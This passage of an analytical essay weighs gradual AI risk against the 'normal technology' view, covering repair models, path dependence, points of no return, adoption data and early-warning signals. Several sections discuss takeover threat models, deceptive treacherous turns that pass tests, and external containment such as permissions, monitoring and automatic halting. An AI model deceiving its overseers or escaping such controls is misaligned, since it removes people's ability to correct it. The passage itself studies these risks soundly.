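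There is little direct evidence on chatbots. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, three weeks of interaction with a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-life social interactions. Another study followed people for four weeks and found no significant effects from the type of chatbot or conversation the researchers assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but unhappiness may have led them to use it more. Both studies also measured effects on individuals over a few weeks, which fall far short of the failure of a society.

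Li and colleagues explain why better evidence is hard to get. A gradual change leaves no single event to investigate, other things in a person's life may have caused it, and researchers have to decide what to measure and for how long. They conclude that the risk's low visibility is no reason to dismiss it, but they don't claim that the risk is as severe as extinction. Low visibility isn't evidence for the risk either, because a harmless technology would also leave nothing to find.

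### Why damage might outrun repair

An account in which societies only decay is incomplete, because societies also repair themselves. Jedlička (2026) makes this criticism of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He says that feedback in their scenarios only reinforces the risk, and that people don't seriously oppose the decline. Historically, people have fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over AI, and activists have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data.

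The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues have a section on whether states, markets and cultures could keep one another in check. But none of them says how strong repair is compared with damage, and the argument depends on that.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Let D be the amount of unrepaired damage in a society. Each year AI adds h units of damage, existing damage causes further damage equal to 10 percent of D, and institutions repair 30 percent of D. If the repair rate never changes, D settles at h/0.2, where new harm balances net repair. Raising h from 1.5 to 2.1 then raises the settled level of D from 7.5 to 10.5. Society is somewhat worse off, but it doesn't collapse, and it recovers from any shock.

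Suppose damage also weakens the institutions that repair it, so the repair rate falls by half a percentage point for each unit of D. The yearly change in D becomes h + 0.1D − (0.3 − 0.005D)D, and the results are very different.

| New harm per year (h) | Level at which damage settles | Extra damage that would start a runaway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 10.0 | More than 20.0 |
| 1.8 | 13.7 | More than 12.6 |
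| 1.95 | 16.8 | More than 6.3 |
| 2.1 | It never settles | None needed |

When h rises by less than a third, from 1.5 to 1.95, the largest shock that society can survive shrinks by more than two thirds. Life would look only moderately worse, but an event that society could once have absorbed would now ruin it. This is a simple version of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, and the effect occurs only when damage weakens society's ability to repair itself. A growing list of AI harms is therefore not enough to support the hypothesis.

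Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect weaker repair. Strikes, votes and revolts have worked because the people in charge needed the people taking part. A strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and an AI-run police force might put down a revolt before it begins. Jedlička's own examples aren't very reassuring, since he acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He also warns against survivorship bias, since people who infer from history that societies correct themselves are living in the ones that did. Resistance could also lead to open conflict between the supporters and opponents of AI, which Jedlička thinks quite possible and which could do more damage than the technology had.

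### Telling accumulation from ordinary disruption

New technology has always destroyed jobs and upset institutions, so layoffs, scams and protests would occur with or without accumulation, and their likelihood ratio is close to 1. How quickly a society recovers from shocks would be better evidence. In the model, when h is 1.5, society recovers half the ground lost to a small shock in under seven years. When h is 1.95, it takes more than twenty. If accumulation is under way, recovery from similar shocks should take longer and longer. Under ordinary disruption, there may be many shocks, but recovery should be about as quick as before. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring that would detect such a trend, but she says it is still an open question which warning signals to look for.

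Damage should also spread from one part of society to another. For example, companies might lay off workers, spend some of the savings on lobbying against worker protections, win, and then lay off more workers. This is the kind of loop Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it requires more than layoffs alone. They suggest tracking how much AI takes part in lobbying and other activities that turn money into political power.

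GDP and wages would be misleading measures of whether people are keeping their influence. GDP can grow while people lose relative power, and in one model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as automation advances, then collapse before it is complete. They propose measuring more directly who makes decisions, by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision, the complexity of new laws, and whether elections still change policy. None of these is decisive alone; laws, for example, were becoming complicated long before AI. It would be stronger evidence of disempowerment if policy stopped responding to voters first, and most, in the places that had automated the most work.

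Comparing countries could help test whether disempowerment is avoidable. Jedlička expects the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, to absorb the shock of automation better than the United States. If Europe adopts AI about as widely as the United States and its citizens keep their influence, disempowerment is avoidable, and Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that it would be "global and permanent" looks doubtful. If Europe instead protects itself by adopting less AI, they can answer that it may become poorer and weaker than its rivals and give in later. Testing that answer would take decades.

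### Early choices that last

Through path dependence, an early step that is harmless, or even useful, can restrict what people can do later, without any accumulation of harm. Keyboards and railway gauges are standard examples. Jedlička describes how Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width, and how the Union victory in the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others.

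Early AI deployments could have lasting effects in a similar way, most obviously by creating dependence. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano argued that if people build a collective system of AIs much more powerful than themselves, they will eventually be unable to reverse the change, because they would have no other way to get things done and the system could stop them. By then, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that opposed going back.

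Power can also become concentrated early. Jedlička points out that a few large companies and their financial backers control most leading AI research in the United States and can influence the lawmakers who might regulate them. Early choices about training data, safety procedures and whose instructions a model should follow, which he calls "foundational imprints", may also carry over into later models. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is especially hard to undo because nobody can recall every copy. Habits of oversight can persist too. A company that has spent years approving its agents' actions without reading them will probably not start reading them when the agents become dangerous.

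Very capable AI would make it easy to rewrite old software or replace a technical standard, so lock-in from purely technical early choices might not last. But it would not make a company or government more willing to give up power, so the argument is stronger for early decisions about who controls AI than for those about how to build it.

### The order of arrival

If early changes shape later ones, it matters which comes first. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an essay from the research group Forethought, compares three possible sequences. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents first drive growth across many industries, and people learn by trial and error how to manage them. In "epistemics first", AI first changes how people find information, make decisions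 and co-ordinate.

The same superintelligence would arrive in a different world in each case. After a silent explosion, today's institutions, more or less unchanged, would have to deal with it. After a turbocharged economy, society might be richer and more experienced with AI, or it might have mass unemployment and a small group of people making the important decisions in private. If epistemics improved first, governments might understand their situation better than any government does now, unless the AI systems they relied on were misleading them.

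These scenarios call for different preparations. Someone who expects a silent explosion should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps plan for a co-ordinated slowdown. Someone who expects a turbocharged economy should work on laws for AI agents and on keeping power balanced. Forethought also thinks people could change the order by investing more in some technologies and slowing the adoption of others. It regards the silent explosion as unusually dangerous and would like tools for better reasoning and co-ordination to arrive early.

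Forethought says that people who would rather concentrate on AGI because they think it matters most are implicitly betting on a silent explosion, or on the same measures being best whatever order the changes come in. It doubts that bet because AI systems already seem close to being able to transform parts of society, and because technology rarely advances in large jumps. It also argues that only people alive before the early changes can influence them, while many more people, and a great deal of AI labour, will probably be available to work on the later ones.

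That last argument is weaker if the later problems need a long head start, as Forethought admits they sometimes might. The order in which changes arrive may also be hard to alter, because companies will build what is profitable. Forethought says its predictions about which changes will come first are tentative, but people can prepare for more than one order without knowing which will occur.

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, expects AI to be only modestly better than people for years, if not decades, before it becomes vastly superintelligent. Training a new model takes hardware and time, however clever the researchers are, and a million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments. Such a long period would give people plenty of time for the practice he wants them to get. When he wrote the essay, he thought AI could not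 take on any large programming job. The conversion of Bun in 2026 shows how much that has changed, but his point about hardware doesn't depend on AI's programming ability.

A short transition would weaken Newman's hopes but not the idea of path dependence. If people have decades with slightly superhuman AI, they can correct early mistakes and form new habits. If they have six weeks, they will have to rely on the laws, habits and distribution of power that already exist. Accumulated harms need time to build up, so a fast intelligence explosion would make them less likely to decide the outcome and early choices more likely to.

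### When it becomes too late

Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the most important date to forecast is the point of no return. He defines this as the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it much. An AI might not rule the world until years later.

Kokotajlo gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman AI is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to align it, competitors are about to build their own, and there isn't time to persuade them of the danger. In the second, weak and narrow AIs are spread through the economy and make so much money that it is politically impossible to slow their progress. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. The last two cases don't require superintelligence to exist yet. They are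 extreme cases of path dependence, in which earlier developments have left no way to change the outcome.

Suppose an AI would take control in 2036 and only an international treaty could prevent it. If the treaty takes five years to negotiate and three to put into effect, the point of no return is 2028, eight years before the takeover. In support, Kokotajlo cites Ord, who says that people should focus on when they can still act rather than on when the event happens. Ord's decisive-event view is therefore compatible with paying close attention to the steps before the event.

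The same arithmetic shows that there is no single point of no return. If someone found a way to enforce the treaty in one year, the date would move to 2030. The date depends on who is acting and what they can do, so it can't be determined from AI capabilities alone. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun.

Political obstacles are particularly hard to date. The discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a "soft" point of no return, where people could still switch the AI systems off but lack the political will to do it. One commenter objects that political will comes and goes, so its absence in one year doesn't make the loss permanent. This is a fair objection to Kokotajlo's second and third examples, but it is weaker if the AI systems themselves influence whether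 the will comes back, through the money they make or through what people read.

Kokotajlo evidently thinks there is still time. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that he and five co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Their plan would slow research, require AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

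## The case that there is no decisive threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will ever cross a threshold at which its effects on society suddenly become overwhelming. They set out this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their newsletter post *AGI is not a milestone*, published that May, is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

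"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The paper predicts that AI will transform the economy over several decades. It argues that AI will spread, do harm and come under control in much the same ways as earlier general-purpose technologies, unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. If this is right, forecasters who watch for superintelligence are waiting for an event that won't come, and the benefits and harms of AI will come from ordinary deployments.

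### Invention, application and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often call "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of the products through society, along with any changes in habits, firms and laws needed to make them useful. Narayanan illustrates this with programming in his slides for a World Bank conference. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and full adaptation might mean software tailored to each user.

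Every stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects. Electric power did not show up clearly in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people, and a better dynamo would not have removed the need for these changes.

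Developing products can also be slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. This took over two decades because developers couldn't safely expand the trials faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress in other consequential work that is hard to simulate. Exam results are weak evidence of how well AI can do such work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, which rewards recall of legal knowledge. Skill at preparing legal filings is harder to test because good lawyers can disagree about strategy.

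Their main evidence on safety-critical fields is a list they compiled of about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", in which an institution predicts what will happen to a person and uses the prediction to make a decision. Courts, for example, use predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the systems on the list used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models.

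Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason AI is adopted slowly, since complex models fail in ways that testers don't foresee. The health software company Epic had a sepsis prediction tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis, so in the tests the model was partly predicting a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

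Even outside these fields, many people can use AI without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They deny that this must lead to a loss of control, because they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but much more powerful, thanks to knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which it would be more intelligent than them. They allow exceptions such as chess, where speed matters so much that a human partner adds almost nothing.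 But they predict that AI won't be much better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting elections, or much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

People can prevent a catastrophe either by stopping capable systems from gaining power or by making sure that powerful systems have good aims. Those who expect superintelligence tend to think the first is hopeless and work on the second, which is alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the first, which doesn't require the AI to have good aims. An organisation can give an AI only the permissions it needs for its task, monitor what it does, halt it automatically when it exceeds set limits, and make its actions reversible.

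"AI as Normal Technology" argues that ordinary caution would prevent the paperclip disaster. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The paper calls deception of the kind in Bostrom's treacherous turn "a mere engineering problem", since developers can inspect the model's internals and use other AIs to detect it.

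This is the weakest part of their case, because a deceptive AI would also do well on minor tasks. Their stronger answer is that limits outside the model can still work when tests fail, since a deceptive AI with few permissions can't do much.

Companies trying to keep up with rivals may still give AI systems too many permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market and regulators to punish this, citing self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber. They admit that social media companies faced no such penalty, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to one product. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although military competition may be the strongest pressure to hand over control too soon.

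### Resilience during deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and research might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also reject the expected-loss argument for watching the endpoint because, they argue, nobody has a record of similar events or a precise model for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

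They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions are wrong. Such policies are hard to find, because a defence against superintelligence can make other risks worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same few models. Attackers could then exploit the same flaw in many of them, as they did with Windows computers in the 2000s.

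Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject such restrictions, which they call nonproliferation, in favour of resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They want early-warning systems, mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and better defences where people use AI. For instance, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can scan for signs of fraud however the sender wrote the message.

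Most of these measures would also be useful if superintelligence were coming. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge one exception, the open release of models, which promotes competition but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend releasing models openly but cautiously, and being ready to change course. A legal scholar adds, in a review on the site Jotwell, that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and job losses.

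They worry most about inequality, surveillance, the decline of the free press and other ways people might use AI to benefit themselves at others' expense. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but they think these harms are unlikely to be existential. Unlike those who fear gradual disempowerment, they expect more and more human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

### The most aggressive adopters

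The best-known reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Kokotajlo and his colleagues there had earlier written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. They say that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, but that the most aggressive ones will determine the pace.

A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can ask a chatbot. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It also argues that companies may be less careful than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its developer briefly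 took it offline and then restored it, and people went on asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this doesn't show how many use it, how often, or for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of free users chose one on any given day. Among paying users, the share was under 7 percent, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

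Much of the difference between 76 and 12 percent probably comes from the questions, since "clinical decisions" could cover much more than diagnosis. A more useful figure would be how often doctors change a treatment because of a chatbot's answer, but neither side has it.

The AI Futures Project also makes a good argument against measuring influence in hours. An official could ask a chatbot for a tariff formula in a single session and affect all of world trade. Some journalists suspected this had happened with the American tariffs of April 2025, though the government denied it.

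### Research inside the laboratories

Most of the economy could adopt AI slowly without affecting the AI Futures Project's main argument. Its scenario depends on early adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories matter most, because their use of AI could start an intelligence explosion.

The usual obstacles to adopting AI are weak in AI laboratories. They are not heavily regulated, their staff are unusually good at using AI, and they can use a new model before anyone else. They don't need to persuade a hospital board or redesign a factory. If AI made their research much faster, it could become superintelligent while most offices were still learning to use older models, and the laboratories could then use it to overcome the remaining obstacles to wider adoption.

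The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a sudden jump either, but it argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. It also disputes the lesson from self-driving cars. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the two decades that the cars needed may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns, which could change. A reader who had taught motorcycle riding objected that learners may already have the relevant reflexes from evolution, which an AI would have to acquire some other way.

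Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI can't remove the most important limits by improving its own design, because those limits lie outside it. A drug still needs trials on people, and an economic policy still needs time to work. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Newman identifies the underlying disagreement as whether a laboratory can build AGI on its own or AGI can develop only through use in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the second view, but they acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

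In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if someone develops and deploys such a system within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Their position is therefore more modest than the subtitle of *AGI is not a milestone* suggests, because it leaves room for a threshold. They think this one, though, either can't be reached soon or would arrive too gradually to work as a threshold. They expect people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The statement's three contributors from the AI Futures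 Project gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Both sides also agreed that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole only moderately, because the remaining parts would become the bottleneck. Suppose that AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast:

| Share of research work automated | Speed of research |
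| --- | --- |
| 50 percent | 2 times as fast |
| 80 percent | 5 times as fast |
| 95 percent | 20 times as fast |
| 99 percent | 100 times as fast |

Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few percent of the work, so a long period of modest gains is compatible with an explosion at the end. But if 20 percent of the work is waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, research can never go more than five times as fast. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of the work AI can't speed up.

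A reader can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy but not about safety, and they say themselves that their arguments on the two subjects barely overlap. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the critic oliviahelens grants that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as merely a tool.

### Adoption and AI-written code in 2026

Firms across the economy have adopted AI much more slowly than the laboratories. In answers to the same US Census survey question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and *AI and Employment* by the economist Alex Tabarrok, both from August 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly five years for half of firms to use AI. The survey figure doesn't measure how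 much they use it, and a firm that uses AI for a few tasks is still far from reorganising around it. Such slow adoption fits the normal-technology view fairly well, although it could speed up as more firms see their competitors using AI.

The laboratories report much higher use. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A year earlier, the AI Futures Project had cited a claim by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code. Both figures come from companies that sell AI coding tools and may count code differently.

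Even if it is somewhat exaggerated, Anthropic's figure supports the claim that laboratories adopt AI much faster than other firms. It doesn't show that their research has sped up by a similar amount. If researchers spent 40 percent of their time writing code and AI eliminated that work, research would be about 1.7 times as fast, or less if they had to spend longer checking the code. An explosion would require AI to take over choosing experiments and interpreting results as well.

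### Whether superintelligence crowds out present harms

If AI is a normal technology, attention to superintelligence might be better directed at harms that AI already causes. This complaint is older than Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In 2017 Seth Baum described a field divided into "presentists", who wanted more attention to near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted more for long-term AI. He argued that the two factions should be reconciled. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought that stories about superintelligence, while important, might distract from more pressing problems. One said that vivid thought experiments make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

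The complaint became much more prominent in 2023, as governments prepared for an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made a similar complaint that year about the effect of superintelligence on policy. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), a House of Lords committee later called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out catastrophe. The paper also objects that wealthy countries' fears about the future can obscure suffering already happening in poorer ones.

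These critics are making a causal claim, and each step of it needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses one version, in which talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, and this distracts people from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, that wouldn't necessarily make anyone neglect present harms. AI companies have their own reasons to worry about those harms, since an offensive or defamatory chatbot damages their brand.

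The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, recording their plans before they collected the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. If worry about one danger displaces worry about another, those who read the catastrophic headlines should have become less concerned about present harms.

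According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms. Respondents were also much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Given the number of participants, this is strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias.

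But a survey respondent can worry about both at once. Legislatures have limited time for debate and foundations have limited budgets, so crowding-out is more likely there than among people reading headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* lists funding, expertise, regulatory attention and the setting of institutional agendas as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

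The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also says that Microsoft had over 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while all companies worldwide had perhaps 125 combined working on alignment. The figure of 125 is extrapolated from a 2022 estimate, and the project has an interest in showing that its concerns are neglected.

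The ratio of researchers in each field can't show whether concern about superintelligence crowds out work on present harms, because that depends on what people would otherwise have done. Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on present harms and 100 on superintelligence. With those same numbers, it could be that 50 of the 100 would have worked on present harms if they had never heard of superintelligence. Or the fear of superintelligence may have drawn 200 newcomers into AI safety and ethics, half of whom ended up working on present harms.

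A better test would follow institutions over time. *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), a review of 200 AI guidelines, classified each by whether it mainly addressed short-term problems, long-term problems or both. Researchers could similarly classify parliamentary debates, regulators' work plans and research grants from before and after the Bletchley summit. If attention to existential risk crowds out work on present harms, the time and money for that work should have fallen more, or grown less, in institutions that took up existential risk than in similar ones that didn't.

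## Whether a trajectory can be recognised from early signals

The test that Narayanan and Kapoor accept is whether anyone deploys strong AGI within a decade, and its result may come too late to be useful. People could settle the matter sooner if early signals differed between a world heading for such a system and one where AI remains a normal technology. The best-known argument about early signals combines the question of whether they differ with the separate question of whether people would act on them.

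### The fire alarm

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nothing short of AGI itself will make everyone agree that AGI is close. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students completed questionnaires while the room filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10 percent of the time.

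Yudkowsky argues that people hide their worry because nobody wants to look frightened, and then take each other's calm as a sign of safety. He thinks a fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke. Once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expected AI to produce warning signs but no clear signal that AGI was close. One reason is that the first impressive tasks AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Some people once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, impressed Yudkowsky more because its methods were more general, but he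 admitted that nobody could know whether it meant AGI was ten years away.

Yudkowsky also argued that even experts can't tell when a breakthrough is near. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. At a conference where prominent AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said that no method would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which AI then scored 50 to 60 percent. A few months later, an unexpected breakthrough on that test fell short of 80 percent.

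A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared forecasting AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of remaining rolls is always twenty, even just before the last one. If AGI depends on insights that arrive at random, a forecaster could reason perfectly and still never feel that AGI was getting closer.

Events since 2017 fit the prediction fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory explainer, lists signs once proposed as decisive, including chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving. AI has since done these things, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. The explainer's own example of a possible alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in 2025, and people still disagreed about how close AGI was.

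Grace (2021), founder of the research project AI Impacts, replied that people rarely need an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stayed in the room even though a real fire alarm was ringing. In another test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She thinks people usually escape danger as evidence builds up, discussion grows and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it, so the sensible response is to correct for the bias and make it easier to express worry.

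Grace seems to be right about how people come to act. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. ChatGPT's release a few months earlier probably helped, but there was no moment when everyone agreed. However, her reply doesn't address Yudkowsky's other claim, that the evidence leaves the distance to AGI unclear, and gradual persuasion only helps if the evidence gives some indication of that distance.

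Yudkowsky chose examples in which experts were surprised, but experts have also forecast some advances correctly. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in their 1995 textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Russell and Norvig could make this forecast because chess has an accepted rating scale and Kasparov's rating was known. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that no such scale exists for machine intelligence in general.

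### Canaries

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed mapping which capabilities depend on which others, then watching for progress on the ones that many others need. This method doesn't require a single scale. They call their warning signs "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

As an invented example, suppose experts agree that an AI needs reliable long-term memory, but not skill at chess, to run a project for months, learn a job from experience and manage staff. A new chess champion would then remove no obstacles to these tasks, while a solution to memory would remove one obstacle to all three. A map of these dependencies would have given people a reason to discount Deep Blue before the match instead of after it. Memory is a plausible choice for the example because Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models they scored were very weak at storing new memories.

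Some researchers have described canaries, or early warning signs, without using that term. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from leading AI companies and universities. One company researcher said the important threshold was a model being able to evaluate its own answers, because progress would then no longer have to wait for people. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

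If they are right, judgement is a better early sign of automated AI research than programming skill. But others would map the dependencies differently. The same company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML R&D". Interviewees at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Any map of dependencies is itself a forecast and can be wrong. Fifty years ago, a panel of experts might well have put chess near the centre.

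A canary also has to give enough notice. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote about canaries that would collapse before human-level AI arrived. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, an EA Forum post, objected that this is reassuring only if there is ample time between the collapse and AGI. If a treaty takes eight years to negotiate and put into effect, as in the earlier example, a canary that gives two years' notice comes six years too late.

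### Why the same data fit several futures

Even an accurate measure of progress may not show where progress is heading. Growth with a ceiling usually follows a logistic curve, which looks almost exactly like an exponential curve at first. If the exponential has reached a value E and the ceiling is K, the logistic value is E/(1 + E/K). The logistic is therefore 1 percent lower than the exponential when E is a hundredth of K, and about 9 percent lower when E is a tenth of K.

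Measurements of AI are much less precise than that. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from the AI-testing non-profit METR, estimated the task horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes for a 50 percent success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which is too wide to detect a 9 percent difference.

An interval that wide would contain the logistic value until E reached about 88 percent of K, when actual progress would be almost halfway to the ceiling. Measuring several models would make the bend detectable earlier, because random errors partly cancel. Errors that affect every model in the same way, such as errors from an unrepresentative set of tasks, would remain.

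The table shows three hypothetical futures that are nearly identical today. In the first, the horizon doubles every four months. The second has the same early growth but a ceiling of 50 hours. In the third, AI starts speeding up its own development today, so the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Future | Today | In one year | In two years |
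| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady doubling | 5 hours | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Growth with a ceiling | 4.5 hours | 22 hours | 43 hours |
| Accelerating growth | 5 hours | 52 hours | About 2,100 hours |

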